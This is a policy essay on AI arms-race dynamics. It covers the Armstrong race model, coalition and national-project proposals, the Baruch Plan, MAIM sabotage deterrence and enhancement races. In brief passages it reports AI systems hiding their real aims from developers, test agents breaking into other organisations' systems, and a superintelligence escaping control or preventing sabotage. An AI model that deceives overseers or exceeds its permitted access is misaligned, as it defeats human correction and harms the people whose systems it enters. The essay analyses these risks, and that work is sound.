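The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader wins the race with a safety level of only 0.2, which gives it an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it allows complete safety.

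Halving enmity therefore does as much good as doubling the lead. All teams are equally hostile in the model, but the derivation depends on how much the runner-up minds losing. This is a problem for a strategy that gains its lead by hurting the rival. Suppose an embargo raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader is then further ahead, but its safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

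Armstrong and colleagues measure the lead in units of capability, so converting it to months requires another assumption. If skipping every precaution would save a developer two years, a six-month lead corresponds to about 0.25. With an enmity of 0.5, that lead gives a safety level of 0.5.

Their formulas also give the average risk when each team's capability is random. The figures below assume that capability ranges from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as the choice between full precautions and none.

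| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk is higher when the teams know more, because a team that sees a close competitor takes chances to beat it. Governments need to see each other's projects to agree on limits, but in a race without limits that openness could make both sides less careful.

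The model leaves out learning during a pause, because each team settles on one safety level. It also leaves out rivals stealing or sabotaging the leader's work, and disasters caused by the losers' AIs. It assumes everyone agrees on how dangerous a given shortcut is. If the runner-up thinks the danger is exaggerated, it will cut more corners than the formula predicts, and the leader will have to be less careful to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. The formula is still useful for seeing what raises or lowers the risk of disaster, but not for estimating the actual probability.

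### One state, or a coalition of democracies

A single government can act fastest. Washington could order every American laboratory to slow down at the same time, which would end the domestic race and the companies' worry that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law. It could also merge the laboratories into one project. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The proposal was meant to win the race, and a government that set up a programme for that purpose might find it hard to stop when AGI was close.

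Marsh accepts that a national project could calm the race at home, but he doubts that it could solve alignment unless the people in charge made that a priority. He also thinks private companies are usually much more competent than governments. A single project would also be a very attractive target for espionage and sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that frontier AI research is vulnerable to both, particularly by China, and examines weaknesses in staff, software, and the supply of hardware and energy.

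A coalition has more resources than a single state. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. Allied countries could set common standards for trusted networks and create a market for key technologies that excludes China, giving their companies enough sales to cut costs and pay for research. This argument concerns the whole AI industry, from chips to devices, and a larger market would not necessarily lengthen the lead in frontier models. But America's lead depends on many suppliers in allied countries, so a coalition would at least make it more secure.

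Amodei made the best-known case for a coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it an "entente". Under his plan, democracies would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this would let democracies set the terms worldwide and help democracy spread.

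Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the entente a delusion because it assumes that whoever builds AGI first will be able to control it. If nobody can, he argued, the democracies lose along with China, and the arms race is a suicide race. He proposed that the United States and China each forbid their own companies to build AGI until those companies can prove they can control it. Both countries would do this out of self-interest, and they could meanwhile compete over "tool AI", which is powerful in particular fields but stays under human control.

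Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work is enough, it matters a great deal who has that lead, and Amodei's plan makes sense. If alignment takes decades, a one-year lead only changes who causes the disaster. Tegmark's argument on this point is stronger than when he published it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have since broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But his proposal needs both governments to believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thinks it can probably control AGI would need a reason other than self-interest to hold back.

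The race model also reveals a weakness in the entente. Sharing the benefits should lower enmity in countries that have little chance of winning. But China can win, and its leaders would hear that the coalition wants military superiority and hopes to spread democracy. They might reasonably regard even a safe American victory as the end of their government, which would put their enmity close to 1.

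### The Baruch Plan and an international monopoly

The United States has tried before to turn a decisive technological lead into an agreement. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would be free to pursue safer work, such as medical research.

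To simplify inspection, the committee proposed that only the authority could run uranium plants. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a country's plant was for, because any national plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks, then settle the controls. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The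 UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any terms. Still, this offer looked bad from Moscow, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its work and admit inspectors before the Americans gave up their weapons, and the Americans would still have known how to make more afterward. If the leading state gives up its advantage last, its rival has to trust it throughout the process.

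Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly should be reconsidered for AI. One organisation would control the most advanced systems, and countries would give up some sovereignty. Monitoring would be less intrusive than under limits on many separate national projects, because inspectors would look for large unauthorised training runs and have less need to judge how each laboratory was using its models. If the organisation were also the only one allowed to build superintelligence, it could take as long as it liked to work on safety.

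That would be the best of the three arrangements, but it needs both the United States and China to join, which makes it a common regime rather than a backup. A coalition could found the organisation without China and reserve a place for it. But until China joined, it would see the coalition as a rival bloc with a lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this from hegemony, in which one actor gains control because its lead keeps growing or because it locks in a temporary advantage. They consider hegemony a real possibility and perhaps the option that raises the most serious ethical concerns. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world, but they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever builds transformative AI.

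### Months of lead, years of work

Kokotajlo thinks a few months won't be enough for alignment, and even a year probably won't be. An AI that understands its situation might hide its real aims until it no longer needs to, so a developer can't simply test a system, fix what goes wrong, and repeat. Developers may also have to stop and retrain a model several times on the way to superintelligence, and some precautions take time however much money is available. He suspects even a decade would be too short if only humans did the research, but with a very large number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers it might take a few years.

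If he is right, Plan C's two to nine months would be far too short, and Plan B's one to three years might be barely enough. Three months could still be enough to discover that a model is deceiving its developers, and the evidence might persuade a government to intervene. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend using some of the pause to demonstrate such problems and to build verification tools that could turn a company's slowdown into a national or international one.

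The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A cautious leader that estimates its lead at two to ten months can safely spend only about two. Secrecy makes the lead harder to estimate. Marsh notes that very secure data centres would protect models from theft but also hide how fast each side was advancing, so better security may force both to assume the worst.

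The leading state will also face pressure not to slow down. A government may sincerely plan to spend its lead on safety, but when the time comes, its AI will be producing new weapons and enormous profits, and someone will point out that China is catching up. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to push ahead too quickly in practice. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model suggests that a company can spend some of its lead, but Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs much longer. If a politician wants to gut safety rules to compete with China, Astral Codex Ten suggests asking him where he thinks all this will end. The leading state could make its promise harder to break by writing the conditions for a pause into law before pausing means giving up weapons and profits.

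A state ahead in embryo editing could wait much longer without losing its lead than a state ahead in AI, but it would learn less from each year of waiting. Computers can run thousands of alignment experiments in a week, while it takes 40 years to find out how healthy an edited child will be at 40.

### Permanent defeat and the people nobody asked

A rival may tolerate being behind for a while, but it has much more to fear from a lead that could become permanent. If Beijing thinks American superintelligence would leave China unable to resist any future demand, it has reason to act first, possibly by sabotaging the project. Washington could promise to share the benefits and respect China's independence. If Beijing believed the promise, enmity would fall and both sides could be more careful. But nobody could make the United States keep its word once it had an overwhelming advantage. To be credible,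 it would have to give China something in advance, such as a share of the compute or a place inside the project, and that would shrink the lead. A smaller lead with much less enmity might still be safer.

The danger at home is similar. Kokotajlo points out that an American president can't realistically use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because threatening to bomb voters wouldn't win an election. Superintelligence could also be used in domestic politics, for persuasion, surveillance and planning against opponents. Marsh adds that a race with China gives leaders an excuse to keep the best models to themselves and to resist transparency on the grounds that it would slow the country down. Greenblatt and Larsen list a world takeover by the leading company as one way competitors could be stopped, though they don't endorse it.

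Marsh wants Congress to create a small joint committee on AGI, with its own expert staff, access to classified information and the power to compel testimony from company heads. Members from both parties would see what the laboratories were doing, and Congress changes less abruptly than the White House. He considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and worries more about company leaders acting in secret. A committee is a reasonable start, but it would need to know about a model before anyone used it to build the next one, and neither American law nor the companies' voluntary promises currently guarantee that.

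Even a well-supervised American project would endanger people who cannot vote in American elections. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and calls that "playing Russian roulette with everyone". A national project would do the same after consulting far fewer people. Its defenders can reply that a careful leader makes everyone safer, including people it never consulted, if a reckless developer would otherwise get there first. That is a good argument for building a lead and spending it on safety research, but it does not give the leader any right to decide afterwards how other countries should live. The leader could show that it claims no such right by publishing its alignment methods, admitting foreign evaluators, and committing to share control of superintelligence before it knows whether it has won.

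## Deterring a rival by threatening its AI projects

If Beijing believes that an American lead in AI could become permanent, it can threaten to wreck the American project before it succeeds, and Washington can make the same threat to Beijing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

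A country can threaten a rival's AI projects without anyone's consent. Unlike a chip embargo, the threat can also affect a project that already has all the hardware it needs. But this would mean two nuclear-armed countries planning attacks on each other's territory.

### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear rival. The most likely way to get there is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Rivals would be at the state's mercy if it kept control of the result, and everyone, including its allies, would be in danger if it lost control. The three conclude that no great power would accept either outcome without acting.

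A rival's possible responses form an escalation ladder, a series of steps that each do more damage than the last. The ladder starts with espionage and covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends with hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the least damaging steps gives the other side a chance to back down. The rival can also use the threat to demand inspections, since a state that wants to avoid sabotage has a reason to show what it is doing.

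Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a crude version of this standoff to develop on its own, and they want governments to make it more stable. Each government would tell the other which AI projects it considers intolerable and how it might respond. Both would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

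### A forecast or a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticize MAIM for confusing a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The recommendation is that they should rely on this threat and keep their own projects exposed to it. The forecast could be right and the result still terrible, in which case governments should try to prevent the standoff.

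In a reply posted under an article, a defender of MAIM conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. He thinks states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and will have good reason to do so if a rival pulls far ahead. He also thinks states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if AI projects become smaller, more secret or better protected.

So far there is little public evidence for the forecast. Donald Trump says "whoever wins AI, wins", and an executive order of November 2025 compared his government's AI programme to the Manhattan Project, as Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recalls. Despite such an open bid for dominance, China has not publicly threatened to sabotage American laboratories. Neither government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM.

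This may change once a decisive lead looks close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, because that is already their job. That is a good answer to the charge that states lack the foresight to prepare, but it is much less certain that a president would order the disruption. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but the danger of losing control easier to ignore.

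### Drawing a line

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what the rival must not do, be able to detect violations, and have a response that the rival expects to be both likely and damaging. The rival must also expect to be left alone if it complies.

MAIM's clearest red line is the intelligence recursion. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that a rival that waited for this would be reacting about as late as possible. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but the views in it are his own. Some people think a recursion could be over before a rival had identified it. A recursion also has no obvious starting point. If AIs do 30% of a laboratory's research in January, 60% in June and 90% in December, the laboratory can present each increase as an ordinary improvement, a tactic strategists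 call salami slicing. A general ban on such progress would be awkward too, because a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and make it clearer through regular talks.

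This shows that a vague line can deter, but it does not solve the problem of gradual automation. Everyone notices when the grid fails, even if they argue about who did it, but a laboratory can replace its researchers with AIs over a year without any obvious sign of the change.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival can see these more easily and has more time to respond. But a line that early would stop advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits, much as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, and think that inspections backed by the threat of sabotage would help enforce them.

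### Seeing the line crossed

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or developing a more advanced model. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of such deterrence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model, which used far less compute than its American rivals, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Progress may also come faster than spies can report it, and from a dozen or more laboratories at once. Each side has reason to spread false information that makes its work look less advanced. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can steal the rival's work.

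An alarm could easily be false, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion, and that American intelligence would detect a recursion 90% of the time but wrongly report one in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, there would be 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of alarms would be real, and a president who attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

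Arnold fears that mutual suspicion could lead one side to strike first. A state that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first, and the rival knows this, so it has even more reason to attack quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that refusing to adopt MAIM would not make China's laboratories more visible. But MAIM could make that uncertainty more dangerous, because both sides' armed forces would prepare strikes and treat certain evidence as grounds for launching them.

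*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also predicts that the threat of sabotage will produce better information by giving states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat is justified but must make the threat to get them. For now, states can get the information by spying instead, because security at most laboratories is lax. That may not last, since the paper also recommends that developers protect their models from theft, which would keep out spies too.

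### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would end a well-funded project. Its owner could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, or start again in a fortified site. Abecassis adds that developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. He cites Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a 90-day training run, the remaining chips could finish it in about 101 days. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

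Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that a powerful state could block their fragile supply chains for months or years. Protecting the data centres and supply chains would take time and money away from research. Their reply answers the objection fairly well for the next few years. It does less to answer Mazarr's doubt about the number of targets, and it weakens as companies add data centres and learn to train one model across several of them.

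In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American military, also argued that a state may have little reason to give in to the threat. Giving in means stopping its project, whereas if it refuses, it loses the project only if the sabotage works.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows when threatening sabotage can deter a state from racing. Holding back together is worth 3 to each state, and racing alone is worth 4. Let *d* be the chance that sabotage stops a lone racer. If a stopped racer returns to 3, racing is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 3*d*, or 4 − *d*, which is never less than 3, so the threat deters nobody. If a stopped racer ends up with 1, because it has wasted its money and made an enemy, racing is worth 4 − 3*d*, and the threat works once *d* reaches one third.

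But MAIM assumes that sole control of superintelligence is enormously valuable. If it is worth 13 instead of 4, *d* has to be at least 83%. That is hard to reach, because *d* is the combined chance of noticing the project in time, deciding to act and succeeding. If each of these stages has an 80% chance, *d* is only about 51%.

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. Denial usually carries less risk of escalation. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, however, a state could compensate by threatening more damage. MAIM would then have to depend more on punishment, meaning attacks near the top of the escalation ladder.

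Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. Sabotage would slow the rival down, make it spend money on protection, and steer it towards research less risky than a recursion. If it fortified its projects and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than deterrence, since a rival that keeps racing under attack has not been deterred. The next steps against such a rival are also the ones most likely to lead to war.

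### Whether anyone would give the order

A state that could destroy a rival's AI project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the United States could deter the attacks on its AI projects that were meant to restrain it.

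Whether a state attacks a rival's AI project depends largely on how likely its leaders think the project is to make the rival dominant. Suppose the state would lose 50 units if its rival became dominant and 100 in a major war. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war. If leaders think there is a 20% chance that the project will bring dominance, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 14.5 from attacking, so they wait. If they think the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 23.5 from attacking, so they attack. Leaders who put the loss from war at 300 would wait in both cases.

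*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive war more or less likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports that a later version of the paper finds that the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter adds that warning leaders about the power of AI could therefore backfire by making them more willing to attack.

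Hendrycks and Khoja argue that although building a data centre looks like ordinary business today, governments may come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. They also say that MAIM works even when nobody can identify the saboteur, since fear of sabotage from any source can discourage a project. This is only a partial answer to Wildeford and Delaney, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want each step of escalation to communicate rising discomfort, and a state cannot do that through sabotage if the victim does not know who is responsible. The victim may also blame the wrong country.

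A threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out in full. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls how the economist Thomas Schelling pictured two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can make a fire more likely, and the other may give way. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder could frighten a rival in the same way. The rival would back down for fear of losing control of the crisis, so MAIM would reduce one risk to everyone by creating another.

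### Sparing the state that holds back

A government that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by obeying the line. In the example where a racer that is stopped gets 1, suppose a state that holds back still has a one in four chance of being attacked by mistake and also getting 1. Restraint is then worth 2.5 instead of 3, and sabotage must stop half of all racers, rather than a third, to make racing unattractive.

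MAIM offers a rival some assurance, since its escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and its inspections are supposed to protect ordinary AI services. But these measures do not remove the saboteur's conflict of interest. A state that sabotages a rival's project also moves ahead in the race, so the victim will suspect that safety was a pretext. The saboteur could answer that suspicion by pausing its own most advanced work too and letting the victim check. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably welcome this, since they want threats to lead to verified limits on both sides. However, a verified pause would require much of the common regime that the two states had failed to negotiate.

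### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still devastate the other after suffering a first strike.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterring an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible | A missile launch, usually within minutes | Large data centres, but hardly the purpose or ability of what runs inside |
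| How fast a lead grows | Slowly, because weapons take years to build | Possibly within months, if AIs take over AI research |
| Whether damage can be repaired | Not in time to matter | Often, from spare chips and saved copies |
| Whether a second strike survives | Yes, mainly on submarines | Perhaps not, if the finished AI can prevent sabotage |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) work, including clear attribution and near-certain retaliation, and find that each is either absent or doubtful in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparing MAIM with MAD is the wrong test, because MAIM threatens action before a rival succeeds and does not depend on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

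They are right about retaliation, but acting first requires more certainty than answering an attack. Under MAD, a leader can wait for proof of an attack because the submarines will survive it and can still retaliate, whereas under MAIM a leader can only act before the rival's AI is strong enough to protect itself. For this reason, Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, and he and his colleagues feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

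A fast recursion could leave China far less time to decide than the original American lead suggests. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China has usually been only about six months behind, which may be too small a lead for the United States to gain dominance. But suppose a recursion makes American research ten times as fast for three months before China is sure what is happening. Measured at the old pace, the United States would gain 30 months of progress and China three, so a six-month lead would grow to 33 months.

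China would have less reason to risk war over AI if its nuclear missiles could survive anything an American superintelligence might do, because losing the AI race would then be painful but not fatal. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* makes a similar case for the United States, arguing that even Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten the country's existence while American nuclear deterrence holds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is less confident that deterrence will hold. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science considerably, an enemy might find new weaknesses in the submarines much faster than the navy can correct them.

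The argument for using MAIM to prevent a rival's dominance is therefore strongest if nuclear deterrence is about to fail, and nobody can yet show that it is. The fear of losing control of AI is a separate reason to act, since a rogue superintelligence would be as dangerous to a country with secure missiles as to one without them.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is, and their results were mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Barack Obama had ordered cyberattacks on North Korea's missile tests in 2014. North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, did not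 go to war over the attacks, but it tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. So a state may be able to covertly sabotage a nuclear-armed rival without starting a war, but it may do little more than delay the rival's programme.

Human enhancement offers few targets for this kind of threat. An attack on a fertility clinic would kill patients and staff to prevent an advantage that might appear in twenty years, and a programme of drugs for soldiers could move to another building in a week. No known form of enhancement would suddenly leave other states helpless, so they have little reason to strike pre-emptively.

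### Strike plans and their alternatives in 2026

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security urged the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. Stokes wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such action and weigh the danger of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness."

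The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting strikes. Stokes had only asked the government to study the option, but a worried official in Beijing might well read that as suggesting strikes too.

MAIM would leave the American project as exposed as the Chinese one, whereas Stokes is concerned with China succeeding first. A threat that stops only China would offer it nothing in return for holding back, and would probably make it fortify its data centres and speed up its work.

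Data centres are already targets in ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But that is little evidence of whether a nuclear power would start a war by attacking another's AI. Rendall and colleagues find that hard to imagine while AI development looks harmless, but they add that leaders risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again if a rival's AIs were plainly improving themselves. They also fear that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, into war.

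Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep pace in AI, and protect their data centres by hiding, dispersing and fortifying them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise puts resilience ahead of slowing a rival down. Protecting projects in this way is almost the opposite of MAIM's advice to keep them exposed. If projects are well protected, neither side gains much by striking first. But they are also harder to inspect, and nobody outside could stop one that was about to lose control of its AI.

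Mazarr's plan is better if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, because no short period would be decisive. If recursive self-improvement brings it abruptly, states would be strongly tempted to break a promise not to attack just when the promise mattered.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a public agreement that anyone who breaks a deal on AI should be punished by more than they gain. He hopes this would also guide a future superintelligence in how to treat the people who built it in breach of the deal. Such a penalty should deter defection in principle, but it depends on someone still being able to punish the winner, or on an AI that respects the agreement. A state that was confident of either would have much less to fear from the race.

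Governments can do some of what MAIM's defenders and critics both favour before settling all this. Washington and Beijing could use the dialogue on superintelligence they agreed to in September to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable. They could start with something visible, such as very large data centres whose purpose the owner refuses to explain. Each should also decide in advance what evidence it would demand before ordering sabotage, and who would have to check it. In the example above, two out of three alarms were false, and a president who waits for an alarm before considering that may have only days to do so.

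## Would states race to enhance their people?

If one country used drugs, implants or genetics to make its people smarter or less prone to fatigue, its rivals might feel they had to follow, whatever their own ethicists advised. Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, argues that this pressure rules out any worldwide regulation of enhancement. He takes no side on whether enhancement is good, but argues that the answer will hardly affect what governments do as long as they operate in anarchy, which political scientists define as the absence of any authority above states that could hold them to their promises.

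Haiden thinks regulation might work inside a country, since ordinary citizens have few ways to evade a determined regulator. But the government itself has a reason to secretly allow what it has banned. He imagines two hostile neighbours, both about to give their soldiers a treatment that makes them tougher and switches off their empathy. A group of ethicists in each country promises the other group to sabotage the programme at home. Even if both groups are sincere, one may fail, and the group that succeeded will have left its country open to invasion by the other's enhanced soldiers. If the treatment were for workers instead, the losing country would suffer unemployment rather than invasion, but neither side could be sure that the other would hold back.

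He also explains why the restraint that has held with nuclear weapons would not carry over to human enhancement. A leader who uses a nuclear bomb expects one in return, but a leader who enhances the country's workers has no more reason to expect an attack than one who builds better schools.

### Institutions, democracies and norms

Haiden considers three things that might make anarchy less severe. One is international institutions, which monitor states for cheating and bring the same governments together repeatedly, so a state that cheats loses future partners. He thinks the gains from enhancement would be too large for this to deter cheating, much as someone who would never dope for a bicycle race against a neighbour might do it for the Olympics. He also expects that countries behind in the research would sign a treaty in the hope of sharing the benefits, while the leading countries would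 stay out.

Democracies rarely fight one another, but they do compete for markets, and parliamentary checks on declaring war do little to stop a government from funding enhancement research. Haiden suspects that voters would throw out leaders who let the country fall behind, but Singapore's experience suggests otherwise. In 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that educated women were having too few children and that the country would run short of talent. The next year his government gave the children of graduate mothers priority in school admissions and offered poorer, less educated women money to be sterilised. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points in that December's election, and the government soon dropped the school scheme. Other grievances contributed to the result, and Singapore was not a model democracy, but its voters did not reward the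 government for trying to produce a more competitive workforce.

Norms can spread from campaigners to governments until people stop questioning them, as happened with votes for women. But letting women vote did not make a state weaker than its rivals. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Haiden notes that American officers considered using them in Korea even as a taboo against them was forming.

He concludes that institutions, democracy and norms all soften the rivalry, but none does so enough. The only remedy he accepts is a world state. He wants people to build it from below by coming to feel loyal to humanity, and suggests that philosophers start by drafting its constitution. He admits that it might become a tyranny with no foreign country to flee to, or break up in a civil war. He offers no fallback if the great powers disagree during the long period before it exists.

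That leaves a large gap, but the paper is weaker on how much enhancements would be worth. Haiden accepts in passing that his argument applies only to enhancements so valuable that going without them would threaten a state's wealth or power. If the benefit is small or slow to arrive, a state can let its rival go first and copy whatever works. The prisoner's dilemma then disappears, because racing alone is no longer worth more than shared restraint. Haiden never estimates how large any enhancement's benefit would be, so his paper can't settle whether states would race.

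### Three other forecasts

In *Brave New World War*, Metzl, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, also expects a race. He imagines a country whose soldiers need only an hour of sleep a night, and doubts that other countries would wait 30 years to see how those soldiers turned out. If a rival such as China enhanced its population, other countries would face what he calls a "genetic Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. They would have to accept decline, start their own programmes, or try to stop the rival's, perhaps by force.

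To prevent this, Metzl proposes a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scientifically advanced members would share basic knowledge with the rest. In return, all members would ban reproductive cloning and genetic changes that pass to later generations. Students from member states would get priority in research programmes abroad, and members would not fund research in countries outside the treaty. A committee of scientists and ethicists would report on each country every year.

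Fukuyama (2002), in *Gene Regime*, thinks that countries should write their own rules first and harmonise them later, since there is nothing to harmonise until they do. He gives the example of medical experiments, where the Nuremberg Code of 1947 had little effect on what doctors did in other countries. The United States built a strong system of rules only after scandals at home, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left many poor black men with syphilis untreated. Fukuyama also argues that a rule can work even if some people break it, just as countries keep their laws against murder although murders still happen.

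Metzl argues that the science moves too fast for countries to act one at a time, but so far it hasn't. He wrote in the late 2000s that some people might control key aspects of their own evolution "perhaps even within a decade", yet most governments have had time to ban edited babies without a treaty. Fukuyama was also wrong to name Asia as the region most likely to opt out of a consensus, since China, Japan, India and South Korea all restrict heritable editing.

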